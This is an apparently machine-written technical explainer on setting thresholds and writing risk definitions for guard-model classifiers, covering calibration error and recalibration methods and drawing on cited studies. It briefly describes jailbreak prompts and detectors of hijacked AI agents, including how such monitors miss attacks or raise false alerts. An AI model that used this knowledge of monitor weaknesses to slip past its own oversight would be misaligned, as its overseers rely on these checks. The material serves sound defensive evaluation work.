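# Setting guard-model thresholds and writing custom risk definitions to reduce false refusals and missed harms

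## How a guard model decides, and what its threshold and risk definition change

A guard model is a classifier that checks what a user sends to an AI system, or what the system answers, against a description of what counts as harmful. Companies run one beside a chatbot or an agent to stop a dangerous request before the main model acts on it, or to hold back an answer before anyone reads it. Many guard models are themselves language models, fine-tuned on examples that people or other models have labelled safe or unsafe. Well-known open guard models include Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and IBM's Granite Guardian. Some guard models also judge the reasoning a model writes before it answers. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guard models, scores them separately on the prompt, the reasoning and the final response.

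A guard model can make two kinds of error. It can pass a harmful item, which is a missed harm, or flag a harmless one, which is a false positive. If the operator blocks whatever the guard flags, a false positive becomes a false refusal for the user. *TWGuard* (2026), which adapts a guard to a local language setting, found in field deployment that false positives can badly degrade the user's experience and raise maintenance costs.

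The operator has two controls over these mistakes. One is the threshold, the risk score at or above which the system flags an item. The other is the risk definition, the text that specifies what counts as a violation. It may be a single sentence or a long policy with examples and exceptions, and with many guard models the operator can write it. Both controls change the number of false refusals and missed harms, but in different ways, so adjusting the wrong one can replace one problem with a larger one.

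### From a yes/no question to a risk score

To query a language-model guard, the operator's software puts the item in a fixed prompt containing the task, the risk definition and the question of whether the item violates that definition. The prompt permits only two answers. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) describes a template that uses "yes" and "no", while Llama Guard uses "safe" and "unsafe".

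Before a language model prints a word it assigns a raw number, a logit, to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To get a risk score, the software keeps the logits z of the two answer tokens, ignores the rest, and normalises the pair into a probability:

p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe))

*FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to open guard models that otherwise give only a one-word verdict. The result depends only on the difference between the two logits. If "unsafe" has a logit of 2 and "safe" a logit of 4, p(unsafe) is about 0.12. The model would print "safe", but an operator with a threshold of 0.1 would flag the item. IBM's version sums the probabilities of spelling variants such as "Yes" and "yes" among the 20 most likely tokens before normalising, so that the score is not too low when the probability of an answer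 is split between two spellings.

An operator who uses the model's printed answer is therefore using a threshold of 0.5, because the model prints whichever of the two answers is more likely. There is no particular reason to prefer that value. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) varied the threshold for three models in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, a test set for Southeast Asian languages and cultures. For ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B, F1 (a combined measure of both kinds of mistake, defined below) peaked at a threshold of around 0.1 and fell as the threshold rose. Changing the threshold made little difference for Gemma 3 27B, a general-purpose model used as a guard, which tended to flag too much at every setting.

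The formula doesn't ensure that the score matches real frequencies, even though it looks like a probability, and guard models are often overconfident. Some commercial services return no token probabilities, only a label such as "low" or "high" or a whole number from 0 to 7. A threshold on such a scale can be set at only a few levels. If the scale measures severity, a higher score means worse content, not a greater likelihood that the content is harmful.

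### Counting the mistakes

An item is either harmful or harmless, and the guard model either flags it or does not, which gives four outcomes. The usual measures are ratios of these four counts. Recall is the share of harmful items that the model flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, and prevalence is the share of all traffic that is harmful. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) gives it as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of harmful items flagged, FP is the number of harmless items flagged, and FN is the number of harmful items missed.

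In an invented example, a service receives 100,000 requests, of which 1,000 (1%) are harmful. It can run the same guard model at a low threshold, A, or a higher threshold, B.

| | Threshold A | Threshold B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests flagged | 950 | 800 |
| Harmful requests missed | 50 | 200 |
| Harmless requests flagged (false refusals) | 4,950 | 495 |
| Harmless requests passed | 94,050 | 98,505 |
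| Recall | 95% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 0.5% |
| Precision | 16% | 62% |
| F1 | 0.28 | 0.70 |

At threshold A, a 5% false-positive rate on 99,000 harmless requests produces 4,950 false refusals, and about five of every six blocked requests are harmless. Moving from B to A catches 150 more harmful requests but refuses 4,455 more harmless ones, or 29.7 extra false refusals for each extra catch. B is therefore the better setting unless one missed harm is worse than about 30 false refusals.

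Thresholds A and B are two points on the same ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and a random ranking has an expected AUC of 0.5. The AUC's weakness for this purpose is that it averages over every threshold, including those that no operator would use. *Cost Curves* (2006) gives this as a reason to keep the whole plot rather than one number.

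### Why prevalence matters so much

The ROC curve has no place for prevalence, and precision depends on it heavily. With prevalence π, precision at a given threshold is

π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate)

When half of all items are harmful, as in many test sets, this formula gives threshold A a precision of 95%. On the service's real traffic, the same guard model and threshold had a precision of 16%.

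A detector can have a decent AUC and still raise mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) studied a close relative of the guard model, a detector that checks the record of an AI agent's tool calls for signs that an attacker has taken it over. One detector had an AUC of 0.879, but with attacks in 2% of sessions its precision was 7.6%, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. In the published evaluations they audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets, and no evaluation varied that share.

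The precision measured when validating a detector depends on the pool of data as much as on the detector. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) gives an example from outside AI safety. One detector averaged 95.5% precision on two pools where nearly every item was a true case, but 18.3% on a third pool where only 10.5% of items were true cases. Using the third pool's prevalence, the formula above predicted 17.7%.

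The formula assumes that recall and the false-positive rate carry over from the test to real traffic, but the false-positive rate often does not. When Abbasi and colleagues changed only the mix of harmless sessions, including more or fewer that superficially resembled attacks, precision moved between 3.9% and 11.7%. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) points out that a test built from deliberately tricky harmless items will tend to overstate false refusals on ordinary traffic. Operators also rarely know their prevalence exactly, so the paper advises them to report precision over a plausible range of prevalence values. It also advises them to consider checking only high-stakes steps, where harmful cases make up a larger share. By its calculation, a defence that leaves 99.9% of harmless interactions alone reaches only 47.4% precision when one interaction in a thousand is an attack.

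### What a missed harm is worth

The comparison of A and B depended on how many false refusals are as bad as one missed harm. An operator who knows that number can compute the threshold directly, provided the guard model's score matches the actual probability of harm. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the rule.

Take an item whose probability of being harmful is p. Let C_FP be the cost of a false refusal and C_FN the cost of a missed harm, and let correct decisions cost nothing. If the system flags the item, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If the system passes the item, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Flagging is the cheaper choice, or at least no dearer, when (1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN, and solving for p gives

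flag when p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a missed harm is 30 times as bad as a false refusal, the threshold is 1/31, or about 0.03. The invented example gives a similar figure. Threshold A flags 4,605 requests that threshold B passes, and 150 of them (3.3%) are harmful, so at this ratio flagging the group is about as bad as passing it. By the same rule, the default threshold of 0.5 implies that both mistakes are equally bad. Few operators would agree with that for instructions on building a weapon, though some might for mild profanity, which is a reason to set a separate threshold for each category of risk.

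The cost rule requires a calibrated score, one where about 3% of the items scored 0.03 are harmful. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) states the same rule and warns that a fixed cost threshold no longer guarantees error rates when the probabilities are overconfident or badly calibrated. Adjusting the scores to match observed frequencies (score calibration) is therefore a separate step that must come before using the rule to choose the cut-off (threshold setting).

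A guard model calibrated on one population is not automatically calibrated on another, either. Elkan proves how a correct probability must change when the prevalence changes and nothing else does. The correction multiplies the item's odds of being harmful by the ratio of the new prevalence odds to the old. Suppose an operator calibrates a guard model on a set that is half harmful, where a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. On traffic with 1% prevalence, the odds shrink by a factor of 99, and the same item has a probability of about 8%. To apply the 0.03 rule there, the operator can either convert every score or keep the original scores and set the cut-off at about 0.77. Applying a cut-off of 0.03 to the original scores would flag far too many items.

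A calibrated score is useful in practice because, when the class balance or the cost ratio changes, the user knows how far to move the threshold without starting again. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) makes this point for medical classifiers.

### Three ways of setting a threshold

Three common ways to set a threshold are to minimise expected loss, to maximise F1, and to choose the lowest threshold that keeps the false-positive rate within a set limit. All three need a calibration set of labelled examples that are used only to choose the threshold, never to report results. The three methods can give quite different thresholds for the same guard model.

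If a missed harm counts as much as 100 false refusals, the errors add up to the equivalent of 9,950 false refusals at A and 20,495 at B, so the cost rule selects A. A 1% cap on the false-positive rate rules out A and leaves B. Maximising F1 on real traffic also selects B, since F1 is 0.28 at A and 0.70 at B. On a test set that is half harmful, however, F1 is 0.95 at A and 0.89 at B, so maximising it selects A. The choice changes because the test set has a different proportion of harmful examples from real traffic, even though the guard model's scores are the same.

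F1 behaves this way because it has no term for harmless items that the guard model correctly passes. Harmless items enter only through the false positives, whose number grows with the share of harmless items in the set. Lipton and colleagues showed that, for calibrated scores, the cut-off that maximises F1 is exactly half the best F1 the classifier can reach. This cut-off can never exceed 0.5, and it depends on the other items in the batch. In their example, an item with a probability of 0.1 is classified as positive if it is the highest-scoring item in its batch, but in a large batch where every other item scores 0.5, it would need a probability above one third. The calculation does not include costs. If 0.70 were the best F1 available on the invented service's traffic, the F1 threshold would be 0.35, more than ten times the cut-off that a cost ratio of 30 calls for.

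Because F1 depends on the share of unsafe items, a useless classifier can score well. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) noted in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that always answering "unsafe" earns an F1 of 2π / (1 + π), where π is the share of unsafe items. On R-Judge, a benchmark of agent records of which 52.7% are unsafe, this rule scores 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models they tested. At 1% prevalence it would score 0.02. F1 is a fair way to compare guard models on one fixed test set, but a poor way to choose a threshold for traffic that is very different from that set.

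A cap on the false-positive rate has the merit of not depending on prevalence. To set it, an operator needs only harmless examples that resemble real traffic, which are easy to collect, and the outcome is a budget that a product team can understand: a 1% cap on 99,000 harmless requests means at most 990 false refusals. The cap is silent about how many harms get through. An operator can turn it round and fix recall instead, as Abbasi and colleagues did when they set a threshold to flag 80% of the attacks in the training data. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) goes to the extreme and also computes a threshold at the lowest score of any known harmful item, so that nothing in the data set slips by. One badly scored item then decides the threshold for everybody. (Methods that attach a statistical guarantee to a limit on missed harm are less brittle.)

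The default in the same work is the Youden index, which maximises recall minus the false-positive rate. In the invented example, it selects A at any prevalence, because A scores 0.90 against 0.795. The index is not neutral between the two mistakes. At 1% prevalence, it treats one missed harm as being as bad as 99 false refusals. Every rule for setting a threshold implies some such weighting, and the cost rule is preferable where the operator can defend a figure, because it makes the weighting explicit.

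### A threshold cuts a ranking and a definition reorders it

A guard model's scores rank items from least to most suspect, and the threshold sets the score at which items are flagged. Moving the threshold changes how many items are flagged, but not their ranking.

Sometimes a guard model ranks prompts well and only its threshold is wrong. Padhi and colleagues ran ShieldGemma 27B on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, and got an F1 of 0.177 from its printed answers but an AUC of 0.880. The model scored most harmful prompts above most harmless ones but answered "no" to nearly all of them. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ExpGuard*, found the same pattern with ShieldGemma 9B on 2,275 prompts about finance, medicine and law. At its default threshold, the model flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts and had a recall of only 10.4% on harmful ones. Lowering the threshold increased both recall and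 false refusals. Recall reached 20.5% when 1% of harmless prompts were flagged and 54.8% when 5% were.

In other cases the guard model's scores rank prompts in the wrong order. On the same prompts, the open guard model WildGuard caught 78.2% of the harmful ones at a false-positive rate of 5%, while ExpGuard, which Choi and colleagues trained for these professions, caught 86.2% at a rate of 1%. No threshold on WildGuard's scores could match ExpGuard's result, because WildGuard caught fewer harmful prompts even at five times the false-positive rate. ExpGuard's training data came from the same pipeline as the test, which may explain part of the gap. Choi and colleagues' example of a request for ways to hide "haircuts" in asset valuations shows why a gap exists. In finance a haircut is a risk-based reduction in an asset's stated value, and hiding one misleads whoever relies on the valuation.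 A guard model that doesn't recognize this meaning scores the request below many innocent questions, so a threshold low enough to catch it would flag those questions too.

ExpGuard's better order came from training, but a new risk definition can reorder items without any training. The definition is part of the prompt, and changing the prompt changes the logits for every item. Tasawong and colleagues tested something similar by telling three general-purpose models to consider a country's cultural norms when judging requests for culturally harmful content. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which, like the AUC, doesn't depend on a single threshold, so a change in it reflects a change in the order. On prompts in Southeast Asian languages, the added instruction raised this area by 7.3 points for a model trained extensively on the region's texts, but lowered it by 2.7 points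 for Llama 3.3 70B and 1.5 for GPT-4o. Better wording helps a model that knows enough to apply it, but may make other models slightly worse.

A pharmacy's guard model might score pharmacists' questions about lethal doses at 0.9 and thinly disguised attempts to buy opioids at 0.3. No threshold would then allow the questions and block the purchase attempts. Raising it above 0.9 would allow both, and lowering it to 0.3 would block both. A risk definition that exempts dosing questions from professionals and describes disguised purchases could make the purchase attempts score higher than the questions, and a threshold between the two scores would then block only the purchase attempts.

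A new definition can also change which items count as mistakes, which a new threshold cannot do. If the pharmacy decides that dosing questions are acceptable, a flag on one becomes a false positive, though it was correct before. The old labels no longer apply to such items, and the old threshold no longer applies because all the scores may have shifted. Padhi and colleagues state that Granite Guardian supports custom definitions but that these require testing. At a minimum, that means relabelling the calibration set under the new definition and choosing a new threshold.

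Microsoft advises Azure AI Content Safety customers who find false positives or missed harms to check the item against the published category definitions first, then try other severity thresholds, and then write a custom category. They should report any remaining errors as a likely problem with the policy's definition or with the model. Trying thresholds before writing a custom category makes sense because a threshold is quick to change and easy to reset, but it helps to check the scores of the misjudged items first. If they fall just on the wrong side of the threshold, a small adjustment may be enough. If harmless requests of one recognisable type score above most of the real harms, the operator can skip the threshold and start on the definition.

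## Nine guard models tested for calibration

The cost rule needs calibrated scores, but until 2024 guard-model developers mostly reported how often verdicts were right and paid little attention to whether scores matched real frequencies. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine open guard models on 12 public datasets and found all nine badly calibrated on average.

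Six of the nine models could judge both user prompts and model responses: three generations of Llama Guard, a defensive and a permissive version of NVIDIA's Aegis-Guard, and WildGuard. The other three, MD-Judge and two classifiers from HarmBench (a benchmark of attacks on language models), could judge only responses. The scores came from the logits of the two answer tokens, normalised as in the formula above.

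### Expected calibration error

The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It uses the model's confidence, meaning the probability the model gives to the verdict it prints. With two possible answers, confidence is never below 0.5. To compute the ECE, sort the verdicts into bins by confidence, take the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct verdicts, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

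ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of verdicts in bin m and N is the total. An invented guard model gives 100 verdicts:

| Confidence bin | Verdicts | Average confidence | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.67 | 20 | 0.60 | 12 (60%) | 0 |
| 0.67 to 0.83 | 30 | 0.80 | 21 (70%) | 0.10 |
| 0.83 to 1.00 | 50 | 0.98 | 42 (84%) | 0.14 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.14 = 0.10, or 10%. Liu and colleagues, who used 15 bins, consider an ECE above 10% poor. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence. A calibrated model's bins lie on the diagonal. The upper two bins here fall below it, which shows overconfidence.

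A guard model with a low ECE can still err mostly in one direction, because ECE pools "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) computed ECE separately for harmful and harmless items. Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model used as a moderator, had an ECE of 3% on harmful items and 73% on harmless ones, because it flagged 85% of the harmless items. OLMo 2 7B had one of the lowest overall ECEs in the study, 12.7%, but missed 54% of the harmful items.

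### What the 2024 tests found

On 1,725 prompts from WildGuardMix, most verdicts from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a confidence between 90% and 100%, but more of those verdicts were wrong than that confidence implied. WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, at 11.4%. Liu and colleagues found that overconfidence was common except in MD-Judge and the two Aegis-Guard models, which were also miscalibrated.

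Calibration error also varied widely around the averages. WildGuard's ECE ranged from 4.4% on one prompt dataset to 33.8% on another, so an operator could not measure it on one dataset and assume the same figure for others.

Most of the Llama Guard models' mistakes were missed harms. On ToxicChat, Llama Guard 3 flagged 5% of the harmless prompts and missed 50% of the harmful ones. An overconfident model probably scores many of the harms it misses close to zero, so lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 would not catch those.

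Calibration was worse on jailbreaks, prompts that an attacker has rewritten to get past a model's safety training. ECE ranged from 34.9% for WildGuard to 69.3% for the first Llama Guard on these prompts, and from 12.1% to 30.8% on the responses to them. Prompt length did not explain the poor calibration, since Llama Guard did about as badly on the shortest attack prompts as on the longest.

WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% despite its ECE of 34.9%. F1 depends only on which side of 0.5 each score falls, while ECE also depends on how far the score is from 0.5. That F1 means at least 87% of the verdicts were right, so overconfidence can account for at most 13 points of the ECE. The rest must come from correct verdicts whose scores were too close to 0.5, and a correction that moves every score closer to 0.5 cannot fix those.

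The guards' calibration on responses also varied with the model that wrote them. Liu and colleagues grouped the attack set's responses by source model and kept ten models. Llama Guard's ECE was 10.5% on responses from Llama 2 and 49.4% on those from Solar. WildGuard's was 9.2% for Qwen and 37.3% for Koala. Each group held only 33 to 69 responses, and small samples inflate ECE, so the exact figures deserve little weight. An operator who replaces the main model should still recheck the guard, because the old calibration set contains the old model's responses.

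Two further tests used prompts with almost no content. When the prompt was a single space, WildGuard gave "safe" a probability of 99.5%, Llama Guard 75.5% and the defensive version of Aegis-Guard 29.4%. These figures show each model's bias toward "safe" or "unsafe" when there is nothing to classify. When the prompt was the word "unsafe", which asks for nothing harmful, Llama Guard's probability of "safe" fell to 18.2%.

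The blank test revealed more about response classification. Llama Guard 3 received 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts, each followed by a blank response. On average, it gave the blank response a 62.9% probability of being safe after safe prompts and 16.4% after unsafe ones. A blank response cannot be harmful, so the model was largely classifying the prompt again.

Some newer models have the same fault. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) paired each of 250 safe responses with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. With the unsafe prompt, the share of responses flagged rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 13 for Llama Guard 4. It barely changed for ShieldGemma and NVIDIA's NemoGuard, which use separate templates for prompts and responses. In the other models, the fault would cause false refusals by blocking safe responses to unsafe prompts.

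### Three ways to recalibrate a finished guard model

Liu and colleagues then tried three corrections that need no retraining. All three need token probabilities, so they do not work on a service that returns only a label.

Temperature scaling divides both logits by one number, the temperature T, before normalising them. For a score p, this is the same as dividing the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), by T and converting back to a probability. At T = 2, a score of 0.90 becomes 0.75, because halving the log-odds takes the square root of the odds, and the odds fall from 9 to 1 down to 3 to 1. A T above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5, and a T below 1 pushes them towards 0 or 1. A score of 0.5 stays the same and no other score crosses it, so the printed verdicts do not change.

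The operator fits T on a set of labelled examples, choosing the value that makes their labels most probable. Few of the 12 datasets came with a set for this purpose, so Liu and colleagues fitted T on XSTest and used the result for every dataset. XSTest has 450 prompts, and its safe prompts are written to resemble unsafe ones.

Contextual calibration needs no examples. The operator gives the guard model a content-free input, such as a space or "N/A", records the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe", and divides each real item's probabilities by them. After renormalising, this multiplies each item's odds of being unsafe by a constant, p(safe) / p(unsafe) for the content-free input. If the model rates that input as more likely safe than unsafe, the correction raises every real item's probability of being unsafe.

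Batch calibration makes the same kind of correction but estimates the lean by averaging the model's probabilities over a batch of real, unlabelled items. The 2024 tests used each entire test set as its batch.

The table gives the average ECE, in percent, before and after each correction.

| Guard model | Prompts: none | Temp. | Context. | Batch | Responses: none | Temp. | Context. | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
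| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 29.1 | 22.7 | 19.4 | 19.1 | 20.5 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 22.2 | 20.0 | 24.1 | 23.2 | 20.5 | 30.2 | 23.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 21.3 | 24.0 | 22.0 | 30.6 | 23.7 |
| Aegis-Guard, defensive | 22.7 | 22.8 | 21.7 | 29.5 | 26.1 | 24.2 | 19.0 | 23.3 |
| Aegis-Guard, permissive | 22.0 | 21.7 | 21.8 | 28.7 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 20.0 | 22.1 |
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 14.0 | 24.1 | 21.3 | 18.8 | 18.3 | 20.8 | 18.6 |
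| MD-Judge | – | – | – | – | 11.4 | 14.5 | 33.3 | 14.6 |
| HarmBench, Llama | – | – | – | – | 28.0 | 26.2 | 38.4 | 27.6 |
| HarmBench, Mistral | – | – | – | – | 17.8 | 14.6 | 26.5 | 19.0 |

Temperature scaling was the safest choice. It lowered the response ECE of every model except MD-Judge and hardly worsened calibration on prompts, but the gains were small, partly because the temperature was fitted on a different dataset, XSTest. That temperature lowered Llama Guard's ECE on WildGuardMix prompts from 28.6% to 26.0%, while one fitted on 100 WildGuardMix examples lowered it to 19.9%. An operator may therefore get better calibration from a hundred labelled examples of its own traffic than from a larger public set.

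Contextual calibration lowered ECE on prompts by 0.2 to 2.9 points for five of the six models, but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. Based on the blank test, this is probably because the method multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 199 for a model that rates a space 99.5% safe, which moves a prompt's score from 0.01 to 0.67. This shift made WildGuard look almost perfectly calibrated on the two datasets that contain only harmful prompts, with an ECE of 0.2% or less. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, where most prompts are harmless, its ECE rose from 33.8% to 58.7%.

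Batch calibration made all six models worse on prompts. It treats a batch's average score as bias, but much of that average may reflect how many items are harmful. Llama Guard 3's ECE on the two all-harmful datasets roughly tripled, from 7.6% to 24.9% and from 8.8% to 23.3%, because the method pulled correct "unsafe" verdicts towards "safe". On real traffic, it would instead push scores towards "unsafe". If the average score is 0.02 because harm is rare, the method multiplies every item's odds by 49, which raises a score of 0.02 to 0.5.

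### What recalibration does to a threshold

Temperature scaling changes the scores but not their ranking, so the ROC curve stays the same. At T = 2, for example, a threshold of 0.75 on the new scores flags exactly the same items as a threshold of 0.90 on the old ones. Contextual and batch calibration also preserve the ranking, as long as the blank input or the batch stays fixed, but they change which items score above 0.5.

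Recalibration therefore does not help an operator who sets the threshold by a cap on the false-positive rate, but it may greatly help one who uses the cost rule. If the rule gives the earlier threshold of 1/31 (about 0.03) and the right temperature is 2, the equivalent threshold on the uncorrected scores is 1/901, or about 0.001. Applying 0.03 to the uncorrected scores would pass every item scored between 0.001 and 0.03, all of which should be flagged under the cost rule.

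No temperature, however, can correct a wrong ranking, which still takes a better model or a better risk definition.

Overconfidence also makes the threshold awkward to set, because the scores crowd together at the ends of the scale. For example, an operator with 1,000 harmless calibration requests and a 1% cap on the false-positive rate can allow ten false positives. If the 40 highest scores all lie between 0.9990 and 1, the threshold might be 0.9995. Raising the difference between the two logits by 0.7 lifts a score from 0.9990 to 0.9995. On traffic where that difference is 0.7 higher for every request, the guard model would flag all 40, and the false-positive rate would be 4% instead of 1%.

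Working in log-odds helps a little. It spreads out the scores crowded near 1 and keeps 0.9999 and 0.99999 from rounding to the same value, but it does not make the model's scores more consistent across datasets.

Lek and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the crowding. They fed XSTest prompts to guard models a tenth at a time and recorded the score after each step. The scores of existing models often jumped from low to near-certain when a suspicious phrase such as "credit card details" appeared, regardless of the rest of the prompt.

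### Guard models released since

*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) later confirmed the overconfidence in Llama Guard and ShieldGemma and found that temperature scaling lowered their ECE. Lek and colleagues measured 13 guard models on seven datasets. Llama Guard 3 had an average ECE of 9.5%, Llama Guard 4 12.7% and the largest Qwen3Guard 13.8%, so a later release is not necessarily better calibrated. Results still depend heavily on the dataset. Qwen3Guard's ECE was 3.2% on one and 26.9% on another.

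These averages are not comparable with the 2024 ones, and even results for the same model and dataset differ. WildGuard's ECE on OpenAI's moderation dataset was 33.8% in 2024 and 20.6% in 2026. ECE is more useful for ranking models within one study than as a fixed property of a model.

LLaDA-Guard, the newer study's own model, had the study's lowest average, 8.75%. It estimates how probable the text would be under the label "unsafe" and under the label "safe", rather than predicting a verdict word. The score is the difference between the two log-probabilities. Every word of the text contributes, which may be why the score rises more gradually.

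Qwen3Guard's results on ToxicChat show how poor calibration can hurt performance when an operator keeps the default threshold. Qwen3Guard ranked prompts better than LLaDA-Guard, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.90 against 0.85, but its F1 at the default threshold of 0.5 was lower, at 0.69 against 0.78. Choosing a threshold on labelled data might well give Qwen3Guard the higher F1.

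Hu found dedicated guard models better calibrated than general-purpose ones, with an average ECE of 13% compared with 20.5%. For the general-purpose models, the best temperatures (T) ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. At T = 9, a score of 0.999 becomes 0.68. These temperatures cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, far more than in the 2024 tests. Hu fitted T on examples from the same pool as the test items, which again suggests that temperature scaling needs fitting data that match the test data. As expected, false positives and missed harms did not change.

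Temperature scaling and contextual calibration are still standard baselines. *UniGuard* (2026) applies temperature scaling to current guard models wherever their scores are available, and describes the empty-input test as a way to detect whether a model favours one verdict by default.

### Guard models that reason before answering

Some newer guard models write out their reasoning before the verdict, which makes the crowding worse. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B for safety classification and ran it with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy, but with the threshold set to flag at most 1% of harmless items, recall was 13.8% with reasoning and 40.0% without.

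To see why, they interrupted the reasoning after each token and recorded the score. In one case with a general-purpose model, the score of a harmless prompt rose from 9% to 99% during the reasoning. The average score over many false positives rose in the same way. When reasoning leads a model to a wrong verdict, the final score is as high as it is for correct verdicts, so a threshold strict enough to discard the mistakes also discards the correct verdicts.

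Two papers by Dongbin Na support the same conclusion. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) compared a small classifier that outputs only a label with a reasoning guard trained on the same data. At a 1% false-positive rate, recall was 44.8% for the classifier and 10.1% for the reasoning guard. Recalibration could not close that gap, because recall at a fixed false-positive rate depends only on how each model ranks the inputs. The two models also differ in architecture, so the comparison by Chegini and colleagues, which used one base model, is better evidence that reasoning itself is responsible.

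*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) studied guard models for images and text. A reasoning guard put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one, so moving the threshold would change almost none of its decisions. A label-only model had an ECE of 4.3%, and 1.5% after temperature scaling. That is well below all the 2024 averages, so guard models are not inevitably overconfident.

Asking a model to state its confidence as a number works worse than using its token probabilities. Chegini and colleagues compared the two methods on QwQ-32B, a general-purpose reasoning model. When the model answered without reasoning, its average recall at a 1% false-positive rate was 30.6% using token probabilities and 10.0% using stated confidence. Models output only a few distinct confidence numbers, so many items tie and no threshold can separate them.

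Telling the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain recovered part of the recall lost to reasoning. On ToxicChat, this instruction raised QwQ-32B's recall at the 1% limit from 21.5% to 40.1%. Averaging the scores from a run with reasoning and a run without also helped in a related task, detecting answers that their source documents do not support. On one dataset of questions about COVID-19, recall at the same limit was 26.6% without reasoning, 70.6% with it and 79.2% for the average. Averaging requires running the model twice.

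## FlexBench and FlexGuard: one model under three levels of strictness

Even a perfectly calibrated score measures only how likely an item is to break the rule. An operator who wants a stricter guard usually wants it to block milder content too, such as insults as well as threats. Lowering the threshold instead makes the guard block items that are less likely to break the rule. This catches milder content only if the model happens to give mild violations lower probabilities than serious ones.

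Google's *Safety settings* guide for developers who use Gemini illustrates the difference between probability and severity with two sentences. "The robot punched me" might have a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", though a reader might find the second more severe.

Yin, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *BingoGuard*, tested whether the probability tracks severity. They graded harmful responses from level 1 to level 4, with a separate rubric for each of 11 topics. For privacy invasion, discussing the subject counts as level 1, general instructions as level 2, detailed instructions as level 3 and actionable ones as level 4. Llama Guard 3's average probability of "unsafe" was above 0.9 at every level and did not rise steadily with severity. The average presumably covers only the responses it flagged, since it flagged just 10.2% of those at level 1. The test set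 had several responses to each of 279 queries, and for 56 of these queries Llama Guard 3's probabilities ranked the responses differently from their severity. The order was usually right, but an operator would have to find the cut-off between mild and severe responses in the narrow range above 0.9.

Both kinds of score can be called "adjustable". *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), a report on a family of guard models from Alibaba, offers operators a configurable risk score, which is the probability of the first token the model prints. Raising the threshold on that score means the model must be more certain before content is flagged, but it does not exempt mild content.

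### Three cut-offs on one set of labels

In February 2026 Ding and colleagues released FlexBench, a benchmark that tests whether one guard model can serve operators with different levels of strictness. It has 2,000 prompts and 2,000 prompt-response pairs from existing public test sets. Every item belongs to one of five severity tiers: benign, low, moderate, high or extreme. Half the items are benign, and the rest are split equally among the other four tiers.

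The three regimes use the same items and tiers, and differ only in where the line between harmless and harmful falls. The last column, calculated from these proportions, gives the F1 of a guard that flags every item.

| Regime | Tiers that count as harmful | Share harmful | F1 of flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Low, moderate, high, extreme | 50% | 66.67 |
| Moderate | Moderate, high, extreme | 37.5% | 54.55 |
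| Loose | High, extreme | 25% | 40.00 |

An LLM first proposed a category and a tier for each item and gave its reasons. Five annotators checked and corrected these proposals, then each reviewed a different part of the data, and a senior annotator settled the disagreements. The LLM and the annotators agreed on 69.9% of prompts and 63.2% of responses. Starting from a proposal raised the annotators' speed from about 25 items an hour to 90, but it may also have biased their labels towards the LLM's, because they saw those first.

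Severity is hard for people to grade. Yin and colleagues had at least three people independently grade each of 200 responses on their similar scale. The Fleiss kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement.

### What tuned thresholds achieved

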